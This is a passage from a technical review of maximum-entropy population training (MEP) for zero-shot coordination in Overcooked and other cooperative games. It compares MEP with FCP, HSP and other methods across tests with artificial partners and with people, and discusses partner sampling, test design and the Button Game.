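| Beginner who wanders about | 20 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 3% |
| Walks counterclockwise | 60 | 180 | 120 | 22% | 75% |
| Walks clockwise | 165 | 180 | 15 | 3% | 22% |

The best possible score is hard to find because it requires training a separate teammate for each partner. Villin and colleagues trained each teammate for 10 million steps, a quarter of the number they allotted to a final agent. At that rate, training teammates for MEP's 15 partners would take nearly four times as many steps as training the final agent.

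A partner's score with its own copy is a substitute that takes little extra compute, because MEP already produces it. Using this score would give beginners low priority, since two beginners together deliver almost nothing. But it would also give low priority to a cook who only carries onions, even though the final agent needs to practise with such partners.

*No Regrets*, a 2024 paper on choosing training environments, found that the usual estimates of regret correlate with how often the agent succeeds, not with regret itself.

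Regret can be misleading even when it is calculated exactly. In the lever example, no agent can match both kinds of partner in a single round, so some regret always remains. Wang and colleagues warn that training may get stuck on such conflicts if it concentrates on the worst case. They use regret to create new partners but train with all the partners equally often.

Regret has also done worse than raw scores in experiments. Villin and colleagues trained final agents with ten partners in two kitchens and compared three ways of choosing among them. They tested the agents with partners they had trained separately and with partners from Melting Pot, a public benchmark:

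| Priority in training | Separate partners, average score | Separate partners, worst score | Melting Pot, average score | Melting Pot, worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (uniform) | 151.4 | 33.6 | 171.8 | 106.3 |
| Low score | 195.7 | 66.0 | 273.8 | 224.9 |
| High regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 206.8 | 148.7 |

Both priorities beat uniform sampling on every measure in the table. This is good evidence for prioritised sampling in general, although each figure comes from only three training runs. The low-score priority did best, but its lead over regret in the worst score with separate partners (66.0 against 65.1) is well within the margin of error. All ten training partners were fully trained, so the experiment didn't test populations that include beginners, where regret should help most.

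You et al. got a similar result when they compared regret with low scores as ways to choose training kitchens. With two methods, using low scores produced agents that did better with a model of human play in all five test kitchens. They argue that regret doesn't measure coordination well, but a poor estimate of regret could equally explain the result.

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, avoid the need for a best teammate by choosing partners with whom the agent's score varies a lot from game to game. The score varies little with a hopeless partner, because it is always low, or with a partner the agent has learned to play well with. In their Overcooked tests, choosing partners this way raised the average score from 90.0 to 94.4, but about four fifths of the gain came from one layout, Asymmetric Advantages. The measure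 can miss partners with whom the agent could still improve. If the final agent scores 60 in every game with the counterclockwise partner, the variance is zero, although a better teammate would score 180.

For a small population, it may be enough to record each partner's share of the games and its score over time. If a partner keeps a large share but its score doesn't rise, the practitioner can train one new agent with that partner alone. If the new agent also scores badly, the partner is probably incompetent and the practitioner can remove it. If the new agent scores well, the partner has a workable convention that the final agent hasn't learned. Only partners flagged this way need an extra training run each.

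## Tests with artificial partners

Researchers test a final agent by pairing it with partners that took no part in its training. Programs are convenient partners because they can easily play thousands of games. MEP's agent usually scores at least as well in these tests as an agent trained by FCP, but the entropy bonus explains only part of the difference. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gave both methods equal populations and equal training. The bonus then added about 7 points a game, a third of the points earned by one soup, and most of that gain came from one kitchen.

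### The matrix game

Zhao and colleagues first tested MEP on the one-step row-and-column game that Lupu and colleagues had used for TrajeDi. They measured how fast final agents learned to score with their own partners and with final agents from other runs. MEP's agents learned faster than TrajeDi's in both cases, whichever settings TrajeDi used.

In a game where each agent acts only once, MEP's bonus is the same as TrajeDi's except that it also rewards individual entropy. The extra randomness may therefore have sped up learning here, although the two methods also compute their updates differently. The game is too short to test whether a final agent learns from MEP's partners to adapt to what its partner does.

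### The human proxy in five kitchens

For Overcooked, Zhao and colleagues used the human proxy that Carroll and colleagues built in 2019. Carroll and colleagues had recorded about 16 games between pairs of people on each layout and divided them into two sets. They trained a network on each set to predict a person's next action, a technique called behaviour cloning. One network can serve as a training partner, and the other is only for tests. Zhang and colleagues built their 2026 test proxies from the same recordings, using five games per layout and three for Forced Coordination.

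Zhao and colleagues trained each final agent with five random seeds and compared MEP with five other methods:

- self-play;
- population-based training, in which a group of agents learn while playing with one another;
- TrajeDi, with the best of three discounts;
- FCP;
- direct maximisation of population diversity, the measure that population entropy replaced.

FCP used a population of ten agents, and the other methods with a frozen population used five. Every population included three saved stages of each agent. MEP's agent scored highest with the proxy on all five layouts.

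MEP's win over direct maximisation supports replacing population diversity with population entropy. MEP also beat FCP, even though FCP had twice as many agents, which should have helped, since FCP did better with ten than with five. But this win is harder to interpret, because MEP differs from FCP in its prioritised sampling as well as in the bonus.

Zhao and colleagues therefore also removed one part of MEP at a time, and they conclude that the best performance requires both parts. However, they published these scores only as bar charts, and their text doesn't say how much each part contributes.

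### How much the bonus adds

Yu and colleagues provide the missing numbers. They re-ran FCP and MEP as rivals to their own method, HSP. Each method trained 12 partners and saved three stages of each, and each final agent then trained for 100 million steps with partners sampled uniformly. The two methods then differed only in the bonus, with $\alpha$ at 0.01. The table gives average scores with the human proxy over five seeds, for each of the two positions the final agent can play:

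| Layout | Position | FCP | MEP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 1 | 282.8 | 291.7 | +8.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 2 | 203.8 | 203.4 | −0.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 1 | 161.3 | 161.8 | +0.5 |
| Coordination Ring | 2 | 161.0 | 164.2 | +3.2 |
| Counter Circuit | 1 | 95.9 | 108.8 | +12.9 |
| Counter Circuit | 2 | 92.7 | 111.1 | +18.4 |

The average rises from 166 to 174, or 4%. On Counter Circuit the gain is 13% in one position and 20% in the other, well beyond the variation between seeds. With a pool of 72 partners instead of 36, FCP scores 91.9 and 90.7 on Counter Circuit, still below MEP with 36.

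The bonus makes almost no difference on Coordination Ring, although training with varied partners should be especially useful there because partners may travel around the ring in either direction. This fits Zhao and colleagues' measurements, in which a bonus weight of 0.01 didn't raise population entropy on that layout.

Two details of the experiment may make the population bonus look weaker than it was in the original study. All the partners, including FCP's, also trained with a small ordinary bonus for their own entropy, so the table shows only the population bonus's additional effect. Also, 12 partners differ more by chance than five do, which leaves less diversity for the bonus to add.

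### Prioritised sampling in the same test

Yu and colleagues left out prioritised sampling because it didn't help their version of MEP. On Counter Circuit, it lowered the scores from 108.8 to 94.4 and from 111.1 to 99.8, which cancelled most of the gain from the bonus. On Asymmetric Advantages, it lowered the score by 7 points in one position and raised it by 15 in the other. The average over all six cases fell from 173.5 to 171.0.

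This contradicts the original ablation, and a difference in the code may explain why. In Zhao and colleagues' program, each update of the final agent uses games with a single partner. Yu and colleagues mix games with many partners in each update, so one easy partner can't train the agent to rely on its habits. Prioritised sampling may have corrected a problem that the newer program doesn't have. Villin and colleagues found a clear benefit from favouring low-scoring partners, but all their partners were fully trained, whereas a third of the partners here were beginners.

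The newer program's better engineering also raised scores on Counter Circuit by about 40 points, two to three times as much as the bonus did. Before Yu and colleagues' study, the best published scores there with these proxies were 54.5 and 55.8. Their version of FCP, which has no bonus, reached 95.9 and 92.7.

Comparisons between papers are unreliable because most authors write their own versions of rival methods and may tune their own method more carefully. Settings also vary. Zhao and colleagues found that TrajeDi did best with a discount of 1.0, but Yu and colleagues ran it at 0.5, and it scored about half as much as MEP on Counter Circuit. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that researchers use several versions of Overcooked that differ greatly in difficulty.

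### Limits of the human proxy

Human proxies are poor substitutes for people. Carroll and colleagues saw their proxies get stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other. When paired with copies of themselves, most of the proxies scored about as well as an average person on three layouts, but much worse on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The bonus therefore helps most clearly on a layout where the proxy plays badly, and part of the gain may come from coping with partners that get stuck, which is less useful with people.

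The proxies are also less varied than people. For every recorded game, Yu and colleagues plotted the share of onions a player put in the pot against the share of soups that player delivered. The proxies' games covered only a small part of the range of human games. This is a natural result of training one network on several people. If one person always cooks and another always serves, the network may learn to do some of each, a style neither of them uses. In *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions*, the cloned agents stood in one place most of the time.

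Some methods can also have an unfair advantage in these tests. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) leaves agents trained with a human proxy out of its proxy tests, because they can score highly with a different proxy without cooperating well with people. MEP doesn't have this advantage, because its training uses no human data. But if researchers repeatedly adjust a method and keep the version that scores best with the proxy, they may gradually fit the method to that proxy.

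### Scripted cooks

Yu and colleagues also tested their final agents with scripted cooks that have strong preferences, such as one that keeps putting onions on the counters. They tried two scripts on each of five layouts. FCP averaged 176 over the ten combinations, and MEP averaged 175.

Some results differ greatly from the average. With the cook that leaves onions on the counters, the bonus added 15 points on Coordination Ring and 25 on Counter Circuit. In an extra test on Counter Circuit, with a cook that puts onions on the middle counter, MEP scored 110.7 in one position, compared with 72.4 for FCP, so the benefit on that layout isn't limited to the human proxy. But on the Many Orders layout, with a cook that prefers tomatoes, MEP scored 57 points less than FCP, and its results varied widely between seeds.

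Another layout, Distant Tomato, shows a kind of variety that the bonus doesn't produce. Cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup for the same 20 points, but the tomatoes are farther away, and a soup that mixes the two earns nothing. When paired with a scripted cook that uses only tomatoes, FCP's agent scored 15.6, MEP's scored 20.1, and HSP's scored 277.9.

Yu and colleagues found that every partner in FCP's pool had learned to make only onion soup, so its final agent kept adding onions to the tomatoes. MEP's agent made the same mistake. At a weight of 0.01, the entropy bonus is probably too small to make up for the extra walking that tomato soup takes. HSP can produce tomato cooks because it gives some partners extra reward for using tomatoes. However, the scripts suit HSP because they are built around the same kinds of events that HSP rewards.

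MEP's partners may still be useful alongside HSP's. Half of HSP's pool is MEP partners, and when Yu and colleagues filled the whole pool with preference-driven partners instead, the two scores on Counter Circuit fell from 107.4 to 94.0 and from 106.6 to 100.4. Near-duplicates in the replacement pool may have contributed to the drop, since they lowered scores in a separate test.

### ZSC-Eval

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*, turned HSP's idea of preference-driven partners into a benchmark. They create the test partners as follows:

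1. Give a partner extra points or penalties for up to three kinds of event, such as picking up a dish, on top of the normal reward.
2. Train it together with a teammate that receives only the normal reward and so learns to be a best response to it.
3. Discard any partner that never manages a delivery with its teammate.
4. From up to 194 candidates, choose a set whose best responses behave as differently as possible.
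5. Add earlier versions of the chosen partners, saved when they were less skilled.

Keeping the normal reward discourages sabotage. Comparing best responses avoids filling the test with partners that look different but need the same help, like the two onion carriers who take different routes. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) still uses this approach, testing its agents with 12 such partners on each layout and having the two players swap starting positions.

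The benchmark also changes the score. For each test partner $\pi_w$, it divides the final agent's score by the score of the partner's best response:

$$\frac{J(\pi_A, \pi_w)}{J(\pi_w^*, \pi_w)}.$$

Suppose an agent scores 60 with one partner, where the maximum possible is 80, and 100 with another, where the maximum is 200. The ratios of score to maximum are 0.75 and 0.5, which correctly show that the agent has more room to improve with the second partner. The best response used to estimate each maximum comes from training, so its score may fall short of the true maximum.

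Wang and colleagues then average only the middle half of the ratios, to make the result more stable. This drops the worst quarter, so failing completely with one partner in five may not lower an agent's score. That is a serious weakness in a test of whether agents can work with unfamiliar partners.

### Results in Overcooked

Wang and colleagues compared seven methods on nine layouts with three population sizes, which makes 27 comparisons. Two of the methods are new here. COLE keeps adding agents to its population during training, and E3T trains with a partner that mixes the agent's own policy with random actions. The average ranks in this table follow from the percentages that they report:

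| Method | Average rank | Times first | Times last |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 2.0 | 13 | 0 |
| MEP | 2.4 | 8 | 0 |
| FCP | 3.9 | 1 | 1 |
| TrajeDi | 3.9 | 2 | 3 |
| COLE | 4.6 | 2 | 1 |
| E3T | 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-play | 6.5 | 0 | 22 |

This is good evidence that MEP tends to beat FCP in Overcooked, and the bonus probably accounts for most of the advantage. Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to only 0.5 because they found that strongly prioritizing hard partners doesn't suit large populations. At that value, the hardest of 36 partners plays in about 4% of the games, compared with 3% under uniform sampling. HSP's lead over MEP is less convincing, because HSP creates half of its training partners in much the same way as the benchmark creates its test partners.

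Ranks don't show how large the differences are. On Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, the methods score about the same and even self-play does well. Gessler and colleagues call the original Overcooked unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

Larger populations generally helped, but the improvement was clear only on the three layouts with several soup recipes. Wang and colleagues also trained the final agents for longer when the population was larger (50, 80 and 100 million steps for populations of 12, 24 and 36), so longer training could explain some of the improvement. FCP gained nothing when its population grew from 24 to 36, which Wang and colleagues attribute to FCP having no mechanism for making partners differ.

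Relative to the best response, all the methods did worse with expert partners, defined as those with above-median self-play scores. Larger populations also helped less with experts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training populations contain too few kinds of skilled partner. Measuring performance as a ratio to the best response may also contribute to the gap. An agent that mostly cooks alone and makes two soups a game would have a ratio of 1 with a weak partner whose best response also makes two, but 0.25 with an expert whose best response makes eight.

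### The choice of test partner

A method's rank can depend on which artificial partners the researchers choose. Wang and colleagues ranked five methods with three kinds of test partner. On Coordination Ring, MEP came first with all three. On Counter Circuit, the ranks were:

| Test partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
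| Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

MEP beats FCP only with the human proxy. A different method ranks first with each kind of test partner: MEP with the human proxy, HSP with ZSC-Eval's partners, and COLE with self-play agents.

Self-play agents are a weak test because they may closely resemble the partners used in training. Wang and colleagues trained MEP populations with different seeds, settings and network designs, and found that the populations behaved much alike, as measured by how often events such as deliveries occurred. A final agent may therefore already be able to work with a "new" partner from another run. The finding also suggests that the bonus leads to a similar range of behaviour each time, and that new seeds don't widen it much.

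Cross-play between the final agents of different methods has a related problem, because one method's training population may happen to resemble a rival's final agent. That method would then have practiced with a partner similar to one in its test, and the others wouldn't have. Removing such partners from a method's test doesn't make the comparison fair, because the methods would then be tested with different partners.

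### Football

Wang and colleagues also tested the methods in a football simulator, in a scenario where three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. They trained each method with three seeds and tested it with 168 combinations of teammates. A score of 1 means that the agent did as well as the best response:

| Method | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TrajeDi | 0.81 | 0.75 to 0.89 |
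| HSP | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| MEP | 0.78 | 0.71 to 0.85 |
| FCP | 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| COLE | 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| E3T | 0.66 | 0.59 to 0.74 |
| Self-play | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.24 |

Training with a population clearly matters here, but the bonus makes no visible difference. MEP and FCP also both scored 0.38 goals per game. The intervals are wide enough that the bonus could still have a small benefit, and the populations had only nine members. Still, MEP's advantage over FCP in Overcooked doesn't appear in this game.

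### PopGen's comparison

MEP remains a common baseline in 2026, for example in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026). The comparison by Teiletche and colleagues is useful because it reports each agent's score with its worst partner, which ZSC-Eval's average leaves out. They tested PopGen, whose training partners are programs written by a language model, and several rivals in four games:

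- Rendezvous: two agents earn 2 points if they meet at the same one of four equally good landmarks.
- Foraging: two agents collect food, some of which neither can lift alone.
- Predator–prey: two hunters can each catch rabbits for 0.5 points or catch stags together for 2.
- Overcooked: two cooks share one large room and also earn points for steps such as filling the pot.

Each game had four scripted test partners. The table gives the average worst-partner score over five runs, with the standard deviation:

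| Method | Rendezvous | Foraging | Predator–prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 31.2 ± 44.6 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 ± 0.52 | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 0.64 ± 0.21 | 11.2 ± 0.5 |
| MEP | 0.62 ± 0.57 | 0.68 ± 0.14 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 2.3 ± 3.7 |
| FCP | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 1.07 ± 0.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Self-play | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 1.04 ± 0.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

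MEP clearly outperformed FCP only in rendezvous, where a bonus for different actions should help most because the four landmarks are equally valuable conventions. Populations of four self-play agents covered only 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one run all four agents settled on the same landmark. In foraging and predator–prey, MEP scored slightly below both FCP and self-play, but the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

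Teiletche and colleagues' version of MEP is weaker than the original in several ways. It has four partners and no saved stages, while their FCP has 12 partners, counting saved stages. Its entropy weight is 0.001 in rendezvous and foraging and 0.005 in the other two games, compared with at least 0.01 in Zhao and colleagues' study, though the weights aren't directly comparable because the games have different rewards. The results apply to one small version of MEP and don't show the best it can do.

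A more serious problem with the Overcooked results is that the self-play and FCP populations had not learned to finish the task, so their final agents had little chance to learn how to help a partner that serves. When Teiletche and colleagues paired their 20 self-play agents with their own copies, serving soup made up 0% of the counted steps for every agent. By contrast, the partners that Zhao and colleagues trained without the bonus repeated a routine that ended in a delivery until the game was over.

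MEP's final agent had a similar weakness. It put an average of only 0.2 onions in the pot per game, and it scored about 2 points with each of the two scripted cooks that serve soup but never fetch onions. CoMeDi's agent scored 141 and 112 with the same two cooks, while PopGen's scored 53 with each. PopGen has the better worst-partner score because its agent scored 36 with a cook that only fills the pot, compared with 11 for CoMeDi's.

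## Tests with people

People score about as well with MEP's agent as with FCP's. In the study that compares the two most directly, the entropy bonus added an average of 2 points a game over five kitchens, a tenth of the value of one soup. At least four studies have paired MEP's agent with people:

| Study | People | Layouts | Games per person | MEP compared with FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Not stated | 5 | One agent each | Higher on average |
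| Yu and colleagues | 60 | 5, with 12 people on each | 24, with four agents | Higher on three layouts, lower on two |
| Wang and colleagues | 145 | 2 | 14, with seven agents | Higher on one layout, lower on the other |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 2, with each person on one | 6, with six agents | Shown only in charts |

Two of these studies included a self-play agent, and in both, people scored lower with it than with MEP's agent. The benefit of training against a population is therefore better established than that of the bonus.

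### The original study

Zhao and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks, and tested agents trained by MEP, FCP and TrajeDi. Each person played with only one agent. Averaged over the five standard layouts, MEP's agent scored highest, and it did about as well with people as people did with each other. Zhao and colleagues published the scores only as a bar chart. They didn't give the number of participants or test whether the differences could be due to chance.

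When each person plays with only one agent, tricks learned with one agent can't raise the score with the next. But a method's score then depends partly on who happened to play with it. Some people are much better at the game than others, so the design needs many participants. It also can't show which of two agents a person would prefer.

The scores for self-play and population-based training came from Carroll and colleagues' earlier study. Zhao and colleagues consider them comparable because the procedure was the same and each person played with only one agent. This design lets researchers add groups later, but people who signed up for the later study may still have been better players or had faster connections. The comparison of MEP with FCP and TrajeDi doesn't have this problem.

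Zhao and colleagues also describe what the agents did in some of the games. On Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-based training agents delivered soup in only one direction, while MEP's agent delivered it in either direction, depending on where the person stood. On Asymmetric Advantages, the same two agents only put onions in pots, while MEP's agent also delivered soup when its partner was busy. A varied population should teach this kind of flexibility. But none of the examples compares MEP with FCP, so they don't show that the bonus was responsible.

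### Five kitchens, with and without the bonus

Yu and colleagues' study, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, gives clearer evidence about the bonus, because their versions of FCP and MEP differ only in the bonus. They recruited 60 volunteers aged 18 to 30, over 90% of whom had never played Overcooked. Each volunteer first played freely with four agents, for as long as they liked, and ranked them by helpfulness. They then played 24 games, aiming to score as high as possible, with three games per agent in each of the two positions.

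The agents waited seven steps before every move. In earlier trials, people had felt uncomfortable with a much faster agent and could contribute little to the score. Zhao and colleagues did not slow their agents, so their scores may depend more on what an agent can do alone.

The table averages the scores over the two positions:

| Layout | FCP | MEP | TrajeDi | HSP | MEP minus FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
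| Asymmetric Advantages | 330.3 | 327.0 | 323.9 | 327.4 | −3.3 |
| Coordination Ring | 182.9 | 188.5 | 180.8 | 187.2 | +5.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 123.0 | 135.7 | 108.8 | 156.6 | +12.7 |
| Distant Tomato | 335.9 | 327.9 | 321.6 | 318.8 | −8.0 |
| Many Orders | 316.9 | 320.6 | 323.6 | 382.5 | +3.7 |
| Average | 257.8 | 259.9 | 251.7 | 274.5 | +2.1 |

MEP and FCP differ by more than half a soup only on Counter Circuit, where MEP leads by 12.7 points. Scores on that layout have a standard deviation of 27 to 29 points. If each of the 12 volunteers counts as one observation, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 11 points, so the lead might be due to chance. Comparing the two agents person by person would be more precise, but Yu and colleagues don't report that comparison. In their test with the human proxy, the bonus also added about 16 points on this layout, which makes a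 real benefit there more likely, although both tests may have used the same trained agents.

Scores with the proxy didn't predict well how people would do with HSP, the method that trains partners with hidden preferences. On Counter Circuit, HSP and MEP scored about the same with the proxy (107 and 110), but people scored 21 points more with HSP than with MEP. HSP's agent was the only one that could pass onions over the middle counter from both sides of the kitchen. People can use this, but the proxy perhaps can't because it often gets stuck.

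Yu and colleagues believe that all four methods already reached the highest possible scores on Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring. If so, tests on these layouts could not have revealed any benefit from the bonus.

### When the person does the adapting

On Distant Tomato, MEP's agent had done far worse than HSP's with the scripted cook that used only tomatoes. With people, MEP's agent scored 328 and HSP's 319.

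MEP's agent was just as inflexible with people. It never correctly added a tomato to a pot that already held some, while HSP's agent did so 1.4 times a game. It also put the wrong ingredient into such pots about twice as often as HSP's agent (0.41 times a game against 0.21). But a person who wants a high score can notice that the agent makes only onion soup and do the same. The scripted cook couldn't, so the agent's inflexibility lowered scores less with these players than with the scripted cook. A person at home who dislikes onions might be less willing to make onion soup.

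Adapting to the agent doesn't always help. Many Orders has three pots, and the best strategy uses all of them. MEP's agent took soup from the middle pot 2.0 times a game, compared with 5.6 times for HSP's, and its teams scored 62 fewer points. Most participants complained that every agent except HSP's ignored the middle pot, even when the participants tried to use it. The person could do little about this, because one slow player can't keep an extra pot going alone. MEP's largest deficit with people therefore came from a strategy its agent hadn't learned, and FCP's agent hadn't learned it either.

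### A larger study disagrees about Counter Circuit

For ZSC-Eval, Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people through a university and kept the data from 145 of them, 70 of whom had played the commercial game before. Each person played one game with each of seven agents on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, in random order. They knew the agents only by the colour of their hats. Wang and colleagues compare the ranks of five methods by their scores with people:

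| Layout | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Counter Circuit | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

MEP again scored higher than FCP on Coordination Ring, but it scored lower on Counter Circuit, where Yu and colleagues had found the largest benefit from the bonus. Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal, because this study had 12 times as many people on that layout as theirs did. If scores varied as much as in their study, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, so a true lead of 13 points would hardly ever be measured as a deficit.

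Either the result from Yu and colleagues' 12 volunteers was misleading or the two studies tested different things. The agents came from separate training runs, and Wang and colleagues' version of MEP gave slight priority to hard partners. Speed may also matter, since Wang and colleagues ran games of 400 steps in about a minute and don't mention slowing the agents down. FCP may also have been only slightly ahead, since ranks don't show the size of a difference.

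Choosing a method by its scores with a human proxy can be misleading. On Counter Circuit, MEP ranked first with the proxy, FCP second and HSP third, but their order was reversed with people. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was still 0.6, but only because COLE and self-play were at the bottom of both rankings. Rankings with the preference-driven partners in ZSC-Eval were closer to those with people, with correlations of 1.0 on Counter Circuit and 0.9 on Coordination Ring. Two layouts and five methods are too few to show that these partners would predict scores with people elsewhere.

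### One short game with each agent

Zhang and colleagues compared FCP and MEP with newer rivals. They recruited 73 people aged 19 to 72 through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and assigned each of them at random to Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. After a tutorial, each person played one game of 200 steps with each of six methods, in random order:

- FCP, MEP and CoMeDi;
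- PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner;
- CEC, which trains one agent by self-play in many kitchens;
- CECP, Zhang and colleagues' own method, which varies both the partners and the kitchens.

For each game, the program picked one of eight agents trained by the method with different random seeds. This makes the result less dependent on a single lucky or unlucky training run.

People scored significantly higher with CECP's agent than with any other. The test favoured MEP in one respect, because its agents had trained in the kitchens where people played and CECP's had not. Zhang and colleagues present the scores in charts and don't discuss how MEP compared with FCP.

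CECP won even though its training partners differed less from one another than MEP's did. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between partners was 0.245 for CECP and 0.409 for MEP on Coordination Ring, and 0.334 for CECP and 0.366 for MEP on Counter Circuit. So a population with more varied behavior doesn't necessarily produce an agent that works better with people. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partner variety, because CECP's agent also trained in many more kitchens and learned to predict the next state of the game.

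That prediction requires some idea of what the partner will do, and CECP's agent predicted people's movements better than chance. Its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled players are easier to predict, so the correlation doesn't show that better predictions raised the score.

A 200-step game gives only a coarse score. At the rate in Yu and colleagues' study, a person and MEP's agent would make about three soups per game on Counter Circuit, so one soup more or less changes the score by about a third. Averaging over about 36 people on each layout reduces this noise. The short game also gives the agent less time to work out what its partner is doing, which may favour methods that adapt quickly.

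### Scores and ratings

After each game, Zhang and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "The agent adapted to me when making decisions." People rated CECP's agent as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way than the other agents. These ratings are consistent with the scores. However, comparing CECP's agent with five others on seven questions allows 35 comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues don't mention correcting for that number.

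Wang and colleagues also found that people's rankings of the agents generally matched the scores, but their procedure made this agreement likely. They asked people to rank the agents by performance, showed them the score during the game, and paid them extra for reaching 160 points.

Yu and colleagues' rankings are more informative because people ranked the agents after playing freely, before the scored games. For each pair of agents, Yu and colleagues subtracted the share of people who preferred one from the share who preferred the other. People strongly preferred HSP on every layout except Coordination Ring, including Distant Tomato, where it later had the lowest score of the four agents, and Asymmetric Advantages, where all the scores were close. Someone who has to give up their own plan to suit the agent may reach the same score but enjoy the game less, and only the ranking would show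 it.

On Coordination Ring, people ranked MEP above HSP, although the two scored within 2 points of each other. People's main complaint on this layout was that agents blocked the way. FCP's and TrajeDi's agents tended to fetch a plate as soon as one pot was full and wait beside it, and they would not take a detour or let the person pass. Yu and colleagues write that only HSP's agent could make way for people, which makes MEP's higher ranking hard to explain. But with 12 people on each layout, one person changing their mind about two agents moves the measure by 17 percentage points.

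### Different kinds of player

An agent can have a good average score but still suit some people badly. Loo and colleagues looked for this in a study with 40 people from a university, who each played 20 games. They tested final agents trained with partners from LIPO, CoMeDi and their own method, which trains incompatible partners partly in a learned simulation of the game. All three agents scored about the same with people on average.

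Loo and colleagues then picked out people who handled plates unusually often or rarely. With those who rarely did, the agent trained on CoMeDi's partners served 1.9 fewer dishes than its average, compared with 1.2 fewer for LIPO and 0.4 fewer for Loo and colleagues' method. This suggests that some agents are better than others at making up for a job the person neglects. It isn't conclusive, because people who handle many plates may be better players, and how often someone needs a plate also depends on the kitchen.

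Their study didn't include MEP. The closest figure comes from Distant Tomato, where Yu and colleagues report separate scores for people who preferred onions. MEP's agent averaged 325 with them, compared with 344 for FCP and 340 for HSP. Its average with everyone was 328, so a shared preference for onions didn't visibly help.

### Short games in one kitchen game

All four studies of MEP used the same simplified cooking game, including the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit layouts. The games were short, and the participants in the studies by Yu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues were all 35 or younger. None of the studies followed people who worked with the same agent for days or weeks, when they might learn its habits or lose patience with them.

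The studies also differ in how well people knew the agents. Yu and colleagues' volunteers practised with every agent before the scored games, while Zhang and colleagues' participants first met each agent in the scored game. The agents had no further training in either study, but practice lets a person learn an agent's convention. This may help explain why most of the methods scored so similarly in Yu and colleagues' study. A delivery robot that meets a new person on every trip needs to work well with people the first time, whereas a household robot could rely more on its owner getting used to it.

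Settling whether the bonus helps people would require a larger study than Yu and colleagues'. If scores vary by 28 points from game to game, as they did on Counter Circuit, and each person plays once, a study would need about 76 people per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 250 per method to have the same chance of detecting a 7-point difference, the average gain from the bonus with the human proxy. Having each person play with both agents in random order would reduce these numbers, because differences in skill between people would largely cancel out.

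## Whether unfamiliar states explain the failures

Varied partners may help a final agent simply because they lead it into more states. An agent may get stuck with an unfamiliar partner because it has never practised the situation, not because their conventions conflict. Gessler and colleagues tested this by starting self-play agents' training games from unusual states. Cross-play scores more than doubled on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, although each agent trained only with a copy of itself.

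Most of the evidence for the population entropy bonus comes from the same kitchens. If an agent can do well there just by practising in more states, a high score doesn't show that it has learned to recognise and follow other conventions.

### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues designed a small game in which agents fail with new partners even though cooperating requires no convention. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of $N$ buttons. Bob can't see the animal, but he sees one of $2N$ light bulbs come on and guesses which animal it was. Both players get 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

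The buttons and bulbs are numbered from 0. If Alice presses button $a$, bulb $2a + b$ lights up, where $b$ is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. The bulb's number is therefore even for a cat and odd for a dog, whichever button Alice presses. Bob could score perfectly with any Alice by checking whether the number is even.

Bob doesn't learn this rule through self-play. Suppose Alice settles on button 3. Bob then sees only bulbs 6 and 7, and he learns what to guess for each. A new Alice who prefers button 5 lights up bulbs 10 and 11, which Bob has never seen. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play, and the agents succeeded with their own partners but failed with partners from other runs. The researchers also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, and he scored perfectly with every partner.

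Random partners are ideal in the Button Game because they light up every bulb, but they are useless in the repeated lever game. So the randomness that the entropy bonus encourages within each partner is a flaw if the aim is to teach conventions, but it can help if the final agent mainly needs to see more states.

The Button Game would become a convention problem if the bulb showed only which button Alice had pressed. The pair would then need a code, such as button 0 for a cat and button 1 for a dog. Bob could practise with every bulb state and still not know which code a new Alice uses.

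### Starting from other agents' states

Gessler and colleagues saw similar failures in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents that Carroll and colleagues had trained stopped making progress. Some stood in a corner, and others kept putting an onion on a counter and picking it up again. The usual steps would still have made soup, but the agents had not learned to follow them with plates on the counters.

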